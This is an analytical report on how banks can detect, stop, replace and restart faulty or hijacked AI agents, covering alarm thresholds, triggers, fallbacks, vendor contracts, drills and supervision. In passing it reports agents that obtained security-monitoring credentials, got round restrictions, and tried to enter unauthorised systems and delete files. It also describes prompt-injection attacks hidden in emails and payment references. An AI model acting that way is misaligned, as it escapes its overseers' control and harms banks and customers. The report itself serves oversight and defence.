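The cap of 100 refunds a day limits the third loss to £5,000, so the head of complaints can check some fee records before she acts. But even very weak evidence of a leak is enough to justify stopping the agent.

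Wang and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They write that halting a legitimate workflow by mistake is often more costly than occasionally missing a violation. But the violations they consider include a manager's approval that arrives after a 60-second limit, and one of their main examples is a trading agent that is dangerous to interrupt. When a violation causes a small loss and stopping the agent is expensive, the same formula gives a high threshold for stopping, so it supports their view in those cases. They give no figures for either cost.

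Under the same formula, an alarm is too unreliable to act on alone if only one in 1,100 is true, because the chance of a real fault is then about 0.09%, well below the 1% threshold. If one in 12 is true, the chance is about 8%, so stopping the agent is worthwhile.

An engineer working at two in the morning cannot tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, so the bank should do these calculations in advance and give staff simple instructions based on them, such as "stop the agent if you suspect a leak".

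### Why staff hesitate

The engineer's threshold for stopping the agent is probably much higher than the bank's, and he may want to be more than 50% sure that the fault is real. This is because everyone would see the outage from a wrong stop and know he caused it, whereas if he waits and the fault is real, the bank bears the loss and several people share the blame. In the £2 million example, letting the agent run at a 30% chance of a real fault means accepting an expected loss of £600,000 to avoid a £20,000 stop.

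The FSB wrote in its June draft that people who oversee AI need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The engineer has the ability, and a written rule can give him the authority, but incentive is harder to provide. The bank could promise not to penalise anyone for a mistaken stop that followed the rule, and it could review decisions to let an agent continue as carefully as it reviews outages. Otherwise staff learn that only stopping an agent gets them into trouble.

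DIGIT reports that in August the NCSC recommended naming the individuals or groups responsible for agents' activity in higher-risk uses. Those named also need the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI had staff on call when a genuine alert arrived on 27 June, and they let the test run.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is an event that the bank has decided beforehand will restrict or stop an agent. It saves the engineer from having to estimate probabilities, and it gives him a reason to act that he can point to afterwards. These four would suit the complaints agent:

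| Trigger | Immediate response | What staff then check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a canary credential | Cut it off from all other systems | Whether it was under attack or tried the decoy by mistake |
| It requests records outside its task, such as those of a customer with no open complaint | Refuse the lookup; after three in an hour, block all lookups | Whether the requests follow a pattern |
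| It reaches its spending cap | Refuse further refunds and let other work continue | Whether the refunds are wrong or the day is just busy |
| A log stops receiving entries | Pause all of the agent's work | Whether the log broke down or someone switched it off |

The last trigger, a missing log, is the easiest to overlook because it harms nobody by itself. But if the agent makes a mistake while the log is missing, the bank may not be able to tell what happened or which customers to notify. The gap can also be part of an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for security monitoring software.

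Hemingway (2026), in the practitioner's blog post *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tests a similar set of controls, including a spending ceiling, a cap on the number of steps, a pause for human approval and a breaker for repeated loops. Hemingway recommends that such controls "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops if the control itself breaks. This suits the complaints agent but creates a problem at scale. If 500 agents write to one log store and the store fails, all 500 pause and the bank needs 500 fallbacks at once.

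Some triggers should make the agent ask for approval rather than shut it down. The FSB's final guidance advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The complaints agent already has such a trigger, the £50 limit on refunds.

### Automatic or human stopping

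Speed is the main argument for automatic stopping. At 30 records a minute, the complaints agent could open 900 strangers' records in the half hour it might take an engineer to wake up, log in and understand the alert. A rule that blocks lookups after the third suspicious one would prevent nearly all of those.

Valente and Zalewski would automate most of these decisions. Their software would first request more evidence. For example, the employee who prompted an agent must confirm that the request was intended, and the team that owns the data must approve it. If these checks fail, the software can cut off access. They expect the software to refer only a tiny percentage of decisions to a person, but they have not measured how often it would be wrong.

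The most obvious objection to stopping agents automatically is that each false alarm leaves work unfinished and customers waiting. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports a warning from the security company Check Point that users look for ways around controls that interrupt work too readily. An employee whose agent is stopped three times a day may start running an unapproved one.

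An attacker can also provoke a stop. A thief who wants the bank's fraud agent offline for an hour while moving stolen money might hide text in payment references that leads the agent to use a decoy credential. Someone could disable the complaints agent every morning by sending a few emails with hidden instructions. To prevent this, the bank can set the suspicious email aside, let the agent continue with other cases, and stop it only if the same behaviour appears in unrelated ones. For the fraud agent, the fallback should be at least as strict as the agent, so that a thief gains nothing by triggering it.

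Check Point would stop a hijacked agent automatically and at once, but steer an overeager one towards a safer way to finish its task. In the company's research tests, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action. Agents offered an alternative also completed nearly as many tasks as they did with no security control. Check Point sells security products, and the tests did not cover a commercial product.

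It may be impossible to tell at first whether an agent has been hijacked or is just doing more than it was asked to. *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?*, a Frontier Enterprise opinion piece about banks in Southeast Asia, lists whether a problem is a failure or an attack among the basic questions a bank should be able to answer about each agent. A bank that can't yet answer should assume an attack until someone has looked into it.

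A graduated response uses automation for the quick, reversible part and leaves the rest to people. On that Sunday morning it might run like this:

1. **2:00:** The agent makes its third suspicious lookup. A rule blocks its access to customer records and payments and pages the engineer.
2. **By 2:30:** The engineer either establishes that the alarm is false and lifts the block, or orders a full stop. If he does not answer, the block stays and the system pages a colleague.
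3. **8:00:** The head of complaints starts the fallback process, and the risk function and compliance staff review what happened.

If a bank pauses an agent over a false alarm, customers wait half an hour for a reply in the middle of the night, which does the bank almost no harm. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the activity continues while responders investigate. A bank whose agent can do serious harm in half an hour should pause it before investigating.

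Wang and colleagues also propose containing more autonomous agents more tightly than less autonomous ones for the same violation. This is reasonable, but an agent's autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm stopping it would do. An anti-fraud agent may be highly autonomous, and switching it off may also do serious harm, so the bank has to consider the two separately.

### What takes over

According to the Hindustan Times story, one source told Reuters that US banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews because shutting down an agent can disrupt this work. The three kinds of work discussed below need different fallbacks.

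**Complaints.** Suppose 300 complaints arrive each day and Dana's team of five can answer 30 each per day. With the agent off, the team answers 150 a day, so 750 customers are waiting after five working days. Once the agent is back and handling all new complaints, the team needs five days to clear the backlog. The bank can tolerate this for a week, but after a month it would probably miss complaint deadlines. It could borrow staff from other departments if they already have the training and system access.

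**Loans.** The main harm from stopping a lending agent is delay. The FSB draft describes a medium-sized commercial bank where generative AI cut the time to prepare a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. If that system stopped, applicants could wait days, and some would go to another lender. A less visible risk is that an employee might assume an unfinished check was complete, for example if the agent stopped after preparing an offer but before checking the applicant's income. The fallback should therefore start each unfinished case from the last step an employee can verify.

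The effect of stopping a fraud-detection agent depends on what it does. The fraud agent in the FSB draft only proposes rules, so the existing rules would keep working without it. It helped the bank cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year, and the bank would lose that benefit gradually as criminals changed their methods. An agent that screens live payments is much harder to replace. If it stops, the bank has to let payments through unchecked, hold them all, or use simpler rules. If the simpler rules held 0.5% of a million daily payments, staff would have 5,000 to review, which at five minutes each would occupy about 52 people for an eight-hour day.

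Some agents also do work that the law requires, such as monitoring transactions for money laundering. If the bank stops one without a replacement, it may break the law. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking an agent that oversees risk could also disrupt supervision of a whole trading desk. The bank should mark such agents in its inventory and name the fallback for each, which must start before the agent is stopped or at the same time.

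The bank should still be able to stop or restrict an agent with that mark. If a monitoring agent wrongly dismisses suspicious payments, leaving it running does not fulfil the bank's duty either. The bank could remove the agent's power to close cases, let it keep raising them, and have analysts review the cases it recently dismissed.

Moss (2025), in *Crash. Hack. Deviate*, warns that when people leave a workflow, their skills weaken and firms forget their manual backups. Moss works for CyberArk, which sells identity security, and offers no data, but the claim is plausible. After two years of approving only unusual cases, Dana may no longer know how to trace a duplicate fee. Handling 5% of ordinary complaints by hand, or 15 a day, would keep her team in practice and let the bank compare their decisions with the agent's.

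A second agent is a poor fallback if it uses the same model, vendor or credentials, because the same fault may affect both. The FSB draft suggests that firms plan to use another provider or continue the service manually.

A bank may need its fallback even when it has not chosen to stop an agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, is one of several US bills to control AI described in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026). It would require developers to restrict or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. If a developer withdrew the model behind the complaints agent, Dana's team would get the emails without warning.

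### Restarting the agent

Pressure to restart builds with the backlog. OpenAI resumed its tests after two days in July, and its agents soon got online again. Before the bank restarts the complaints agent, it should meet four conditions:

1. **Staff have preserved the evidence.** They copy the logs, the agent's instructions and memory, and the model version before anyone changes them. A restart may overwrite some of these.
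2. **They have found the cause.** For the 400 wrong refunds, they can run the same complaints through a test copy of the agent, confirm that it repeats the error, and check that the correction removes it.
3. **They have reviewed its permissions.** They remove any access the agent did not need and replace any credential that someone may have copied.
4. **Someone other than the owner has approved the restart.** The head of complaints has 750 customers waiting, so she is badly placed to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

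If nobody can find the cause, the bank could restart the agent under limits that would contain the fault if it recurred, such as 10 refunds a day with Dana approving each one. If no limit would contain it, as with an unexplained leak of customer records, the agent should stay off.

The fourth condition needs its own safeguard, because the risk function loses little by refusing and may therefore keep asking for more evidence. The bank could require it to answer within two working days and, if it refuses, to list the missing evidence. Its reviewers should also interview the agent's owner and the staff who work with the agent, much as the security team in Valente and Zalewski's design may interview a restricted employee and the employee's manager.

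The backlog can cause a new incident when the agent restarts. Dana's team may have answered some of the waiting emails without marking them as closed, so the agent could refund those customers a second time. It would also receive days of complaints at once and quickly reach its daily cap. Staff should therefore reconcile the mailbox with the payments log, then release the old complaints to the agent in small batches.

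## Governance measures that need no new law

A bank can give an agent its own identity, rehearse a shutdown and ask a vendor for logs without any new law. It may need outside pressure to do so, because these measures cost money and don't attract customers. Supervisors can press banks under their existing powers, banks can bind their vendors by contract, and auditors and insurers can ask for proof that the measures are in place. There is much more guidance on these measures than evidence that they work.

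### What supervisors can already do

The FSB's final guidance of 15 October covers agents throughout the financial sector. It consists of 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The MindForge toolkit, which Singapore's central bank developed with financial firms, is also advisory.

According to InfoCom, the final text ties the level of human oversight to the importance and risk of each use and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the text's warning that agents' capabilities can change "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". A yearly review of the complaints agent's permissions is therefore not enough, and the bank should also review them whenever someone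 connects the agent to a new system, such as the mortgage system.

Advice can carry more weight once supervisors start asking firms about it. In its briefing *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices in the June draft to influence supervision and recommends that firms compare their own governance with them.

Without new legislation, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the heads of the largest banks it supervises on 7 July and told them to submit plans against AI-driven cyberattacks by 31 October. Dünya's *Bankalarda yapay zekâya sıkı denetim* reports that each plan had to name the responsible departments, the resources and a timetable, and that the ECB will compare the plans and follow up on gaps. The letter concerns attacks on banks more than mistakes by their own agents, but the ECB could use the same method to ask every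 bank how long it takes to stop an agent.

According to sources cited by Khaleej Times, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have begun by asking banks what limits they place on agents, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and whether they can track and audit agents' decisions.

In November the OCC, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for discussing AI with banks. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US government's new official term for AI, sets out 16 topics and four illustrative levels of risk. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners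 also consider whether the bank can reverse what the system does.

The complaints agent is hard to place on this scale. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, puts payment agents that act on their own at the top. The complaints agent pays customers on its own, but only £50 at a time. An examiner might reasonably rate it lower because its refunds are small and higher because it can access every customer's record.

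Under the OCC's supervisory framework, examiners may check whether the people overseeing an AI agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). An engineer who is nominally in charge of an agent and can see an alert, but has no right to disable the agent, would fail that check.

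However, the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and created no new requirements. In April the OCC (2026) and other US regulators revised their guidance on model risk (the harm that faulty models can do), but left out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. They announced plans to ask the public for information about it.

The measures so far differ greatly in legal force:

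| Measure | Status | What a firm has to do about its agents |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, for EU financial firms | Binding law | Test important systems, put certain terms in vendor contracts and report major incidents |
| FINRA's supervision rules, for US brokers | Binding rules | Supervise agents' work under a reasonably designed system |
| The ECB's July letter | Demand under existing powers | Submit a plan against AI-driven cyberattacks |
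| US regulators' October questions | Supervisory inquiry | Explain how it limits, tracks and stops agents |
| The OCC's framework | Guide for examiners | Nothing directly |
| FINRA's considerations on agents | Advice | Nothing directly |
| The FSB's 12 practices | Advice | Nothing directly |

Even a binding duty can leave an agent untested. DORA requires most firms to test, at least once a year, the systems that support critical or important functions. The invented bank rated the complaints agent's importance as low, so it might conclude that the yearly test does not apply, even though the agent can open every customer's record.

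There is little evidence yet that supervisors' questions have changed what banks do. US banks are reviewing their shutdown and backup procedures, but the sources in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) attribute this to OpenAI's incidents and do not mention the regulators. Questions are also ineffective when a bank can answer them without testing anything. Almost any bank will say yes if an examiner asks whether it can shut down an agent. The examiner would learn more by asking when the bank last tried, and at what time the customer database accepted the agent's last request.

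### Contracts with vendors

If the hypothetical bank rents its complaints agent, the vendor may hold the logs, control the stop button and learn of faults first. A contract can settle most of this in advance. The bank can insist on such terms when it buys or renews the product, because the vendor still wants its business then.

The FSB's June draft recommends contract terms on monitoring, audit, access to information, continuity and termination, without wording for any of them. The OCC would have examiners ask whether contracts settle who pays when an AI tool causes harm, and whether vendors must warn banks before changing how their AI works, according to PYMNTS. For the complaints agent, the bank might ask for these terms, with time limits that are only illustrative:

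| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Obstacle it removes | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to stop | The bank may suspend the agent at any time, without giving a reason or paying a penalty | Waiting for the vendor's consent | Jobs in the vendor's queues keep running |
| Notice of faults | The vendor reports errors in the agent's behaviour within 24 hours, including those at other customers | The bank does not know what the vendor has seen | The vendor does not regard a wrong £5 refund as an error |
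| Notice of changes | The vendor announces a new model or tool 30 days ahead | Behaviour changes and nobody knows why | The notice goes to the purchasing department and not to the agent's owner |
| Logs | The bank gets a copy of every action as it happens | The bank holds only part of the record | Entries name the vendor's service and not the agent |
| Help in an investigation | An engineer responds within four hours, day or night, and the vendor preserves the evidence | Staff cannot find the cause | The vendor does not know why the model behaved as it did |
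| Proof that access has ended | The vendor lists every key, session and waiting job, and shows that each has ended | The bank cannot tell whether the agent has stopped | One of the vendor's own suppliers still has access |

The 30-day notice period for changes needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which the vendor should install at once and announce the same day. For other changes, the bank needs to use the 30 days to test the new version, for example by running last month's complaints through it and comparing the refunds.

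In the EU, DORA already makes some of these terms compulsory. Contracts with technology vendors must include termination rights with minimum notice periods, and vendors must help with incidents that involve their service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. For services that support critical or important functions, the bank must have rights of access, inspection and audit. These provisions do not guarantee that the bank can get a list of waiting jobs, which is the most useful term for the complaints agent.

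Banks worried about agents have recently shown that they can rewrite a contract quickly. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that while other large US banks blocked customers' AI agents, Wells Fargo changed its online terms, from 24 November, to reserve the right to limit or end an agent's access at any time. These terms apply to customers' agents, not the bank's own, but a clause giving a bank the right to stop a vendor's agent could be just as short.

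Under the same terms, Wells Fargo treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, and accepts no duty to monitor such agents. A vendor in a strong bargaining position could impose similar terms on the invented bank and count everything the complaints agent does as the bank's own decision. A small bank has little power to refuse a large AI company's standard terms. The FSB draft mentions pooled audits, in which several firms examine one vendor together, and banks could likewise agree on a common list of terms to request.

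No study seems to have measured whether such clauses shorten incidents. Contracts are also slow to enforce. If the vendor doesn't answer the phone on a Sunday night, the agent could open thousands of records by morning, even if the bank may later have a good claim for damages. The bank therefore still needs its own way to block the agent.

### Technical standards

Shared revocation signals could cut most of the 43-minute delay during which a disabled agent kept reading customer records. Standards for tokens that name both the agent and the employee would help investigators.

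The OpenID Foundation approved final versions of its specifications for sharing security events in September 2025, so vendors can build on a stable text. The specification for cancelling all of a user's tokens with a single request is still a draft. NIST's February paper on agent identity is a starting point for a project rather than a finished guide.

None of these bodies can make a bank or vendor adopt anything, but a bank can refuse to buy a product that ignores revocation signals. It should ask for a demonstration, because support for a standard may cover only some events or some kinds of account, as Microsoft's does. In the demonstration, the vendor disables a test agent and the bank checks when the product refuses the agent's next request.

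The main weakness of a standard is that one unconnected system, such as the customer database, can undo its benefit. It also doesn't help a firm decide whether to disable the agent, and it doesn't stop refunds already in a queue.

### Four times to measure

A drill is the most direct way to find out whether a bank can notice and stop an agent. Testers plant a harmless incident in the bank's systems and time the response. Because they know exactly when the incident began, they can measure how long the bank took to notice it, which is often impossible after a real incident.

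Four times cover the whole response, and each starts where the previous one ends:

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first harmful action | A person or an automatic rule recognises that something is seriously wrong |
| Time to decide | Recognition | The order to stop, from a person or a rule |
| Time to revoke | The order to stop | The last request that any system accepts from the agent |
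| Time to confirm a complete stop | The last accepted request | Staff can account for all the work the agent had started |

Time to revoke is the easiest figure to get wrong, because an engineer may stop timing when the login service shows the agent as disabled. The correct figure comes from the logs of the database, mail server and payments system.

### A scorecard for the complaints agent

Suppose the bank's audit team runs two drills with dummy customers. In the first, at 14:00 on a Monday, the team uses the agent's identity to pay £5 to each of ten dummy accounts that are owed nothing. In the second, at 02:00 on a Sunday, the team emails the agent hidden instructions to open the records of several other dummy customers.

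If the agent ignores the hidden instructions, that is a good sign, but the alarm remains untested. The team would then have to make the suspicious lookups itself, again using the agent's identity.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Wrong refunds: target | Wrong refunds: result | Hidden instructions: target | Hidden instructions: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 19 hours | 17 hours 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
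| Time to decide | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | Immediate, by rule | Immediate |
| Time to revoke | 5 minutes | **43 minutes** | 1 minute | Under 1 minute |
| Time to confirm | 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | 4 hours | **Cannot be determined** |

In the refund drill, the nightly reconciliation found the payments, and a clerk read its report at 7:30 on Tuesday. The head of complaints ordered the agent stopped at 7:55, but the database kept accepting its token until 8:38. Staff had accounted for every refund by 11:50. In the drill with hidden instructions, an automatic rule blocked the agent at the database and the payments system after the third suspicious lookup. But the outside company that sends the bank's emails could not list which emails were still waiting to be sent, so nobody could confirm that the agent had been fully stopped.

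The refund drill took 21 hours and 50 minutes in all, and detection accounted for about 80% of that:

17 h 30 min ÷ 21 h 50 min ≈ 0.80

Cutting the time to revoke from 43 minutes to 3 would shorten the whole response by only 3%. That is hardly worth the effort for small refunds under a daily cap, but if customer records are leaking at 30 reads a minute, saving those 40 minutes would prevent 1,200 reads. The bank should therefore judge each of the four times by the harm that can happen during it, rather than add them into one score.

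One successful drill is weak evidence, and even ten are less reassuring than they seem. A bank that misses a quarter of such incidents would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

A bank that misses a quarter of drills on average would pass all thirty less than 0.02% of the time. Thirty timed shutdowns of a working agent would be too disruptive, but planting thirty wrong refunds over a year would cause little disruption. The bank could test detection every couple of weeks and the full shutdown twice a year.

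### How drills go wrong

Staff who know a drill is coming will read their alerts more carefully that day, so only a few people should know the date. One of them must be able to call off the drill if a real incident begins. The bank also has to keep the drill's dummy customers out of its financial accounts and regulatory returns.

A more serious weakness is that testers tend to plant incidents they have already thought of, which are the same ones the detection rules cover. Scenarios from outside the bank help. According to the FSB draft, a UK group of authorities and firms maintains a shared library of severe but plausible scenarios, including one in the 2026 edition where an attacker uses AI agents to create false staff accounts and commit fraud. The bank could also build drills from other firms' mistakes, such as on-call staff dismissing an alert as normal.

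Some evidence supports testing agents before they reach customers. DIGIT, citing the final FSB text, reports that a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB chose this single, unnamed firm as an illustration. The example shows that such tests can find serious faults, but not how often they do or whether the firm could have stopped the same agents in live use.

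### What auditors can add

Someone other than the people who run the agent should assess the drill. Internal auditors can take the four times from system logs instead of staff notes, and can repeat a failed test once the department reports that it has fixed the problem.

Auditors can test the human approvals too. The FSB's draft suggests investigating cases where people always approve what an agent recommends. If an employee approves all 400 of an agent's refund requests, an auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent is very good or the employee has stopped reading. The auditor could add five plainly wrong requests to the employee's queue over a month, with the payments blocked, and count how many the employee rejects. The OCC has also warned that a person who merely clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight, according to PYMNTS.

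The same test could feel like a trap. If Dana is approving everything because she has 90 seconds for each request, the bank should change her workload before it criticises her judgement.

Any firm can order such an audit, and a supervisor can ask to see the result. When an audit fails, it is usually because the auditor checked only documents. A bank can have a written shutdown procedure, a named owner and a signed yearly review while its database still accepts revoked credentials.

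### Sharing incidents

Sharing incident reports would help most with faults that each firm sees too rarely to spot a pattern, such as the vendor's faulty update that affected 50 banks. A shared record could show the pattern within days. In its draft, the FSB advises firms to exchange information securely on AI incidents, near misses and unusual performance, for instance through the industry's existing centres for sharing information on cyber threats. The FSB's final practices still include information sharing, according to InfoCom.

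A useful entry could be short, giving the vendor, the model version, the tool involved, what the agent did, how somebody noticed and what ended it. It would not need customers' names.

OpenAI's July incident offers some indirect evidence that this works. Business Standard reported that, after it became public, several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams to study how the models had got round their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses. But that incident was famous, and it is less clear that a bank would act on a two-line notice about another bank's £5 refunds.

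Firms also have reasons not to share incidents. A shared report could reach a regulator, a journalist or a customer's lawyer, and the firm with the best detection would have the most to report. A centre that removes firms' names before passing reports on would reduce this problem, though in a small market people may still guess which firm was involved. Firms can only share incidents they notice, so this measure depends on detection more than it improves it.

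### Insurance

Unlike a voluntary code, an insurer could in principle charge more to a bank that has never measured how long it takes to shut down an AI agent. There is little sign that insurers do this yet. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI. The report also found a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, though the percentage probably reflects a very low starting point, since hardly anyone used generative AI at work in 2021.

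For now, the invented bank should check whether its existing insurance policies cover the four hard cases. A policy against hacking may not pay for 400 refunds that the bank's own agent made with a valid token. A policy against employees' errors may not apply either, since the agent is not an employee. Insurance also pays only after the harm, and a bank that feels well covered may do less to prevent it.

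### The dispute over voluntary measures

In its July reply to the FSB, GFMA argued for principles that suit each firm's risks and do not single out a technology. It asked that the FSB's practices and case studies not become prescriptive, and welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI also carries risks.

The objection is sound for details that change quickly. A rule that every access token must expire within five minutes would be pointless for a system that checks each request with the login service. Case studies from a large international bank may also be a poor fit for a small lender. The objection is much weaker against a requirement to measure results, such as showing how long it takes to stop a given agent. That requirement does not favour any technology, and a small bank with one agent could meet it in an afternoon.

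Critics reply that firms can ignore advice. US state attorneys general warned Congress in September that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) notes that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The OCC's November framework has since narrowed that gap, but it is only a guide for examiners.

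Not every measure short of a new law is voluntary. The ECB's letter set a deadline, and US supervisors can already order a bank to correct unsafe or unsound practices, whether or not a document about AI exists. The critics are right that advice alone puts little pressure on a bank that doesn't want to follow it. Their case becomes much stronger if examiners only record that a bank cannot show its controls work, and do not act on it.

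By contrast, the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would create a new legal duty for AI developers, aimed at catastrophic damage. It would not cover a bank with a faulty AI agent handling complaints.

### Which measures depend on which

Some of these measures are of little use until others are in place:

| Measure | What it needs first | What it then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, named owner and separate identity for each agent | Nothing else on this list | Everything below |
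| Vendor contract | An inventory that shows which vendors supply agents | Logs, notice of faults and proof that access has ended |
| Revocation signals | A separate identity, and vendors whose products accept signals | A shorter time to revoke |
| Drills | An owner with authority to stop the agent, a working fallback and the vendor's cooperation | Measured times for auditors, supervisors and insurers |
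| Audit | Logs the agent cannot change | Confidence that the drill results are true |
| Incident sharing | Detection, and a common way to describe faults | Better drills and earlier warnings |
| Insurance | Reliable drill and incident records | A financial reason to improve |

Supervision is hard to place in this order. Examiners need drill results, because otherwise they will have only documents to review. But many banks may not run drills until a supervisor asks for the results, and a vendor is more likely to join a drill if its customers can show that an examiner has asked about it.

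Based on this order, a bank with little time could begin with the agent that has the widest access to customers' data. It could give that agent an owner and its own identity, prepare the fallback, and run one drill to time how long it takes to shut the agent down. The bank would probably learn from the drill which contract term or revocation signal is missing, and could fix that before starting on the next agent.
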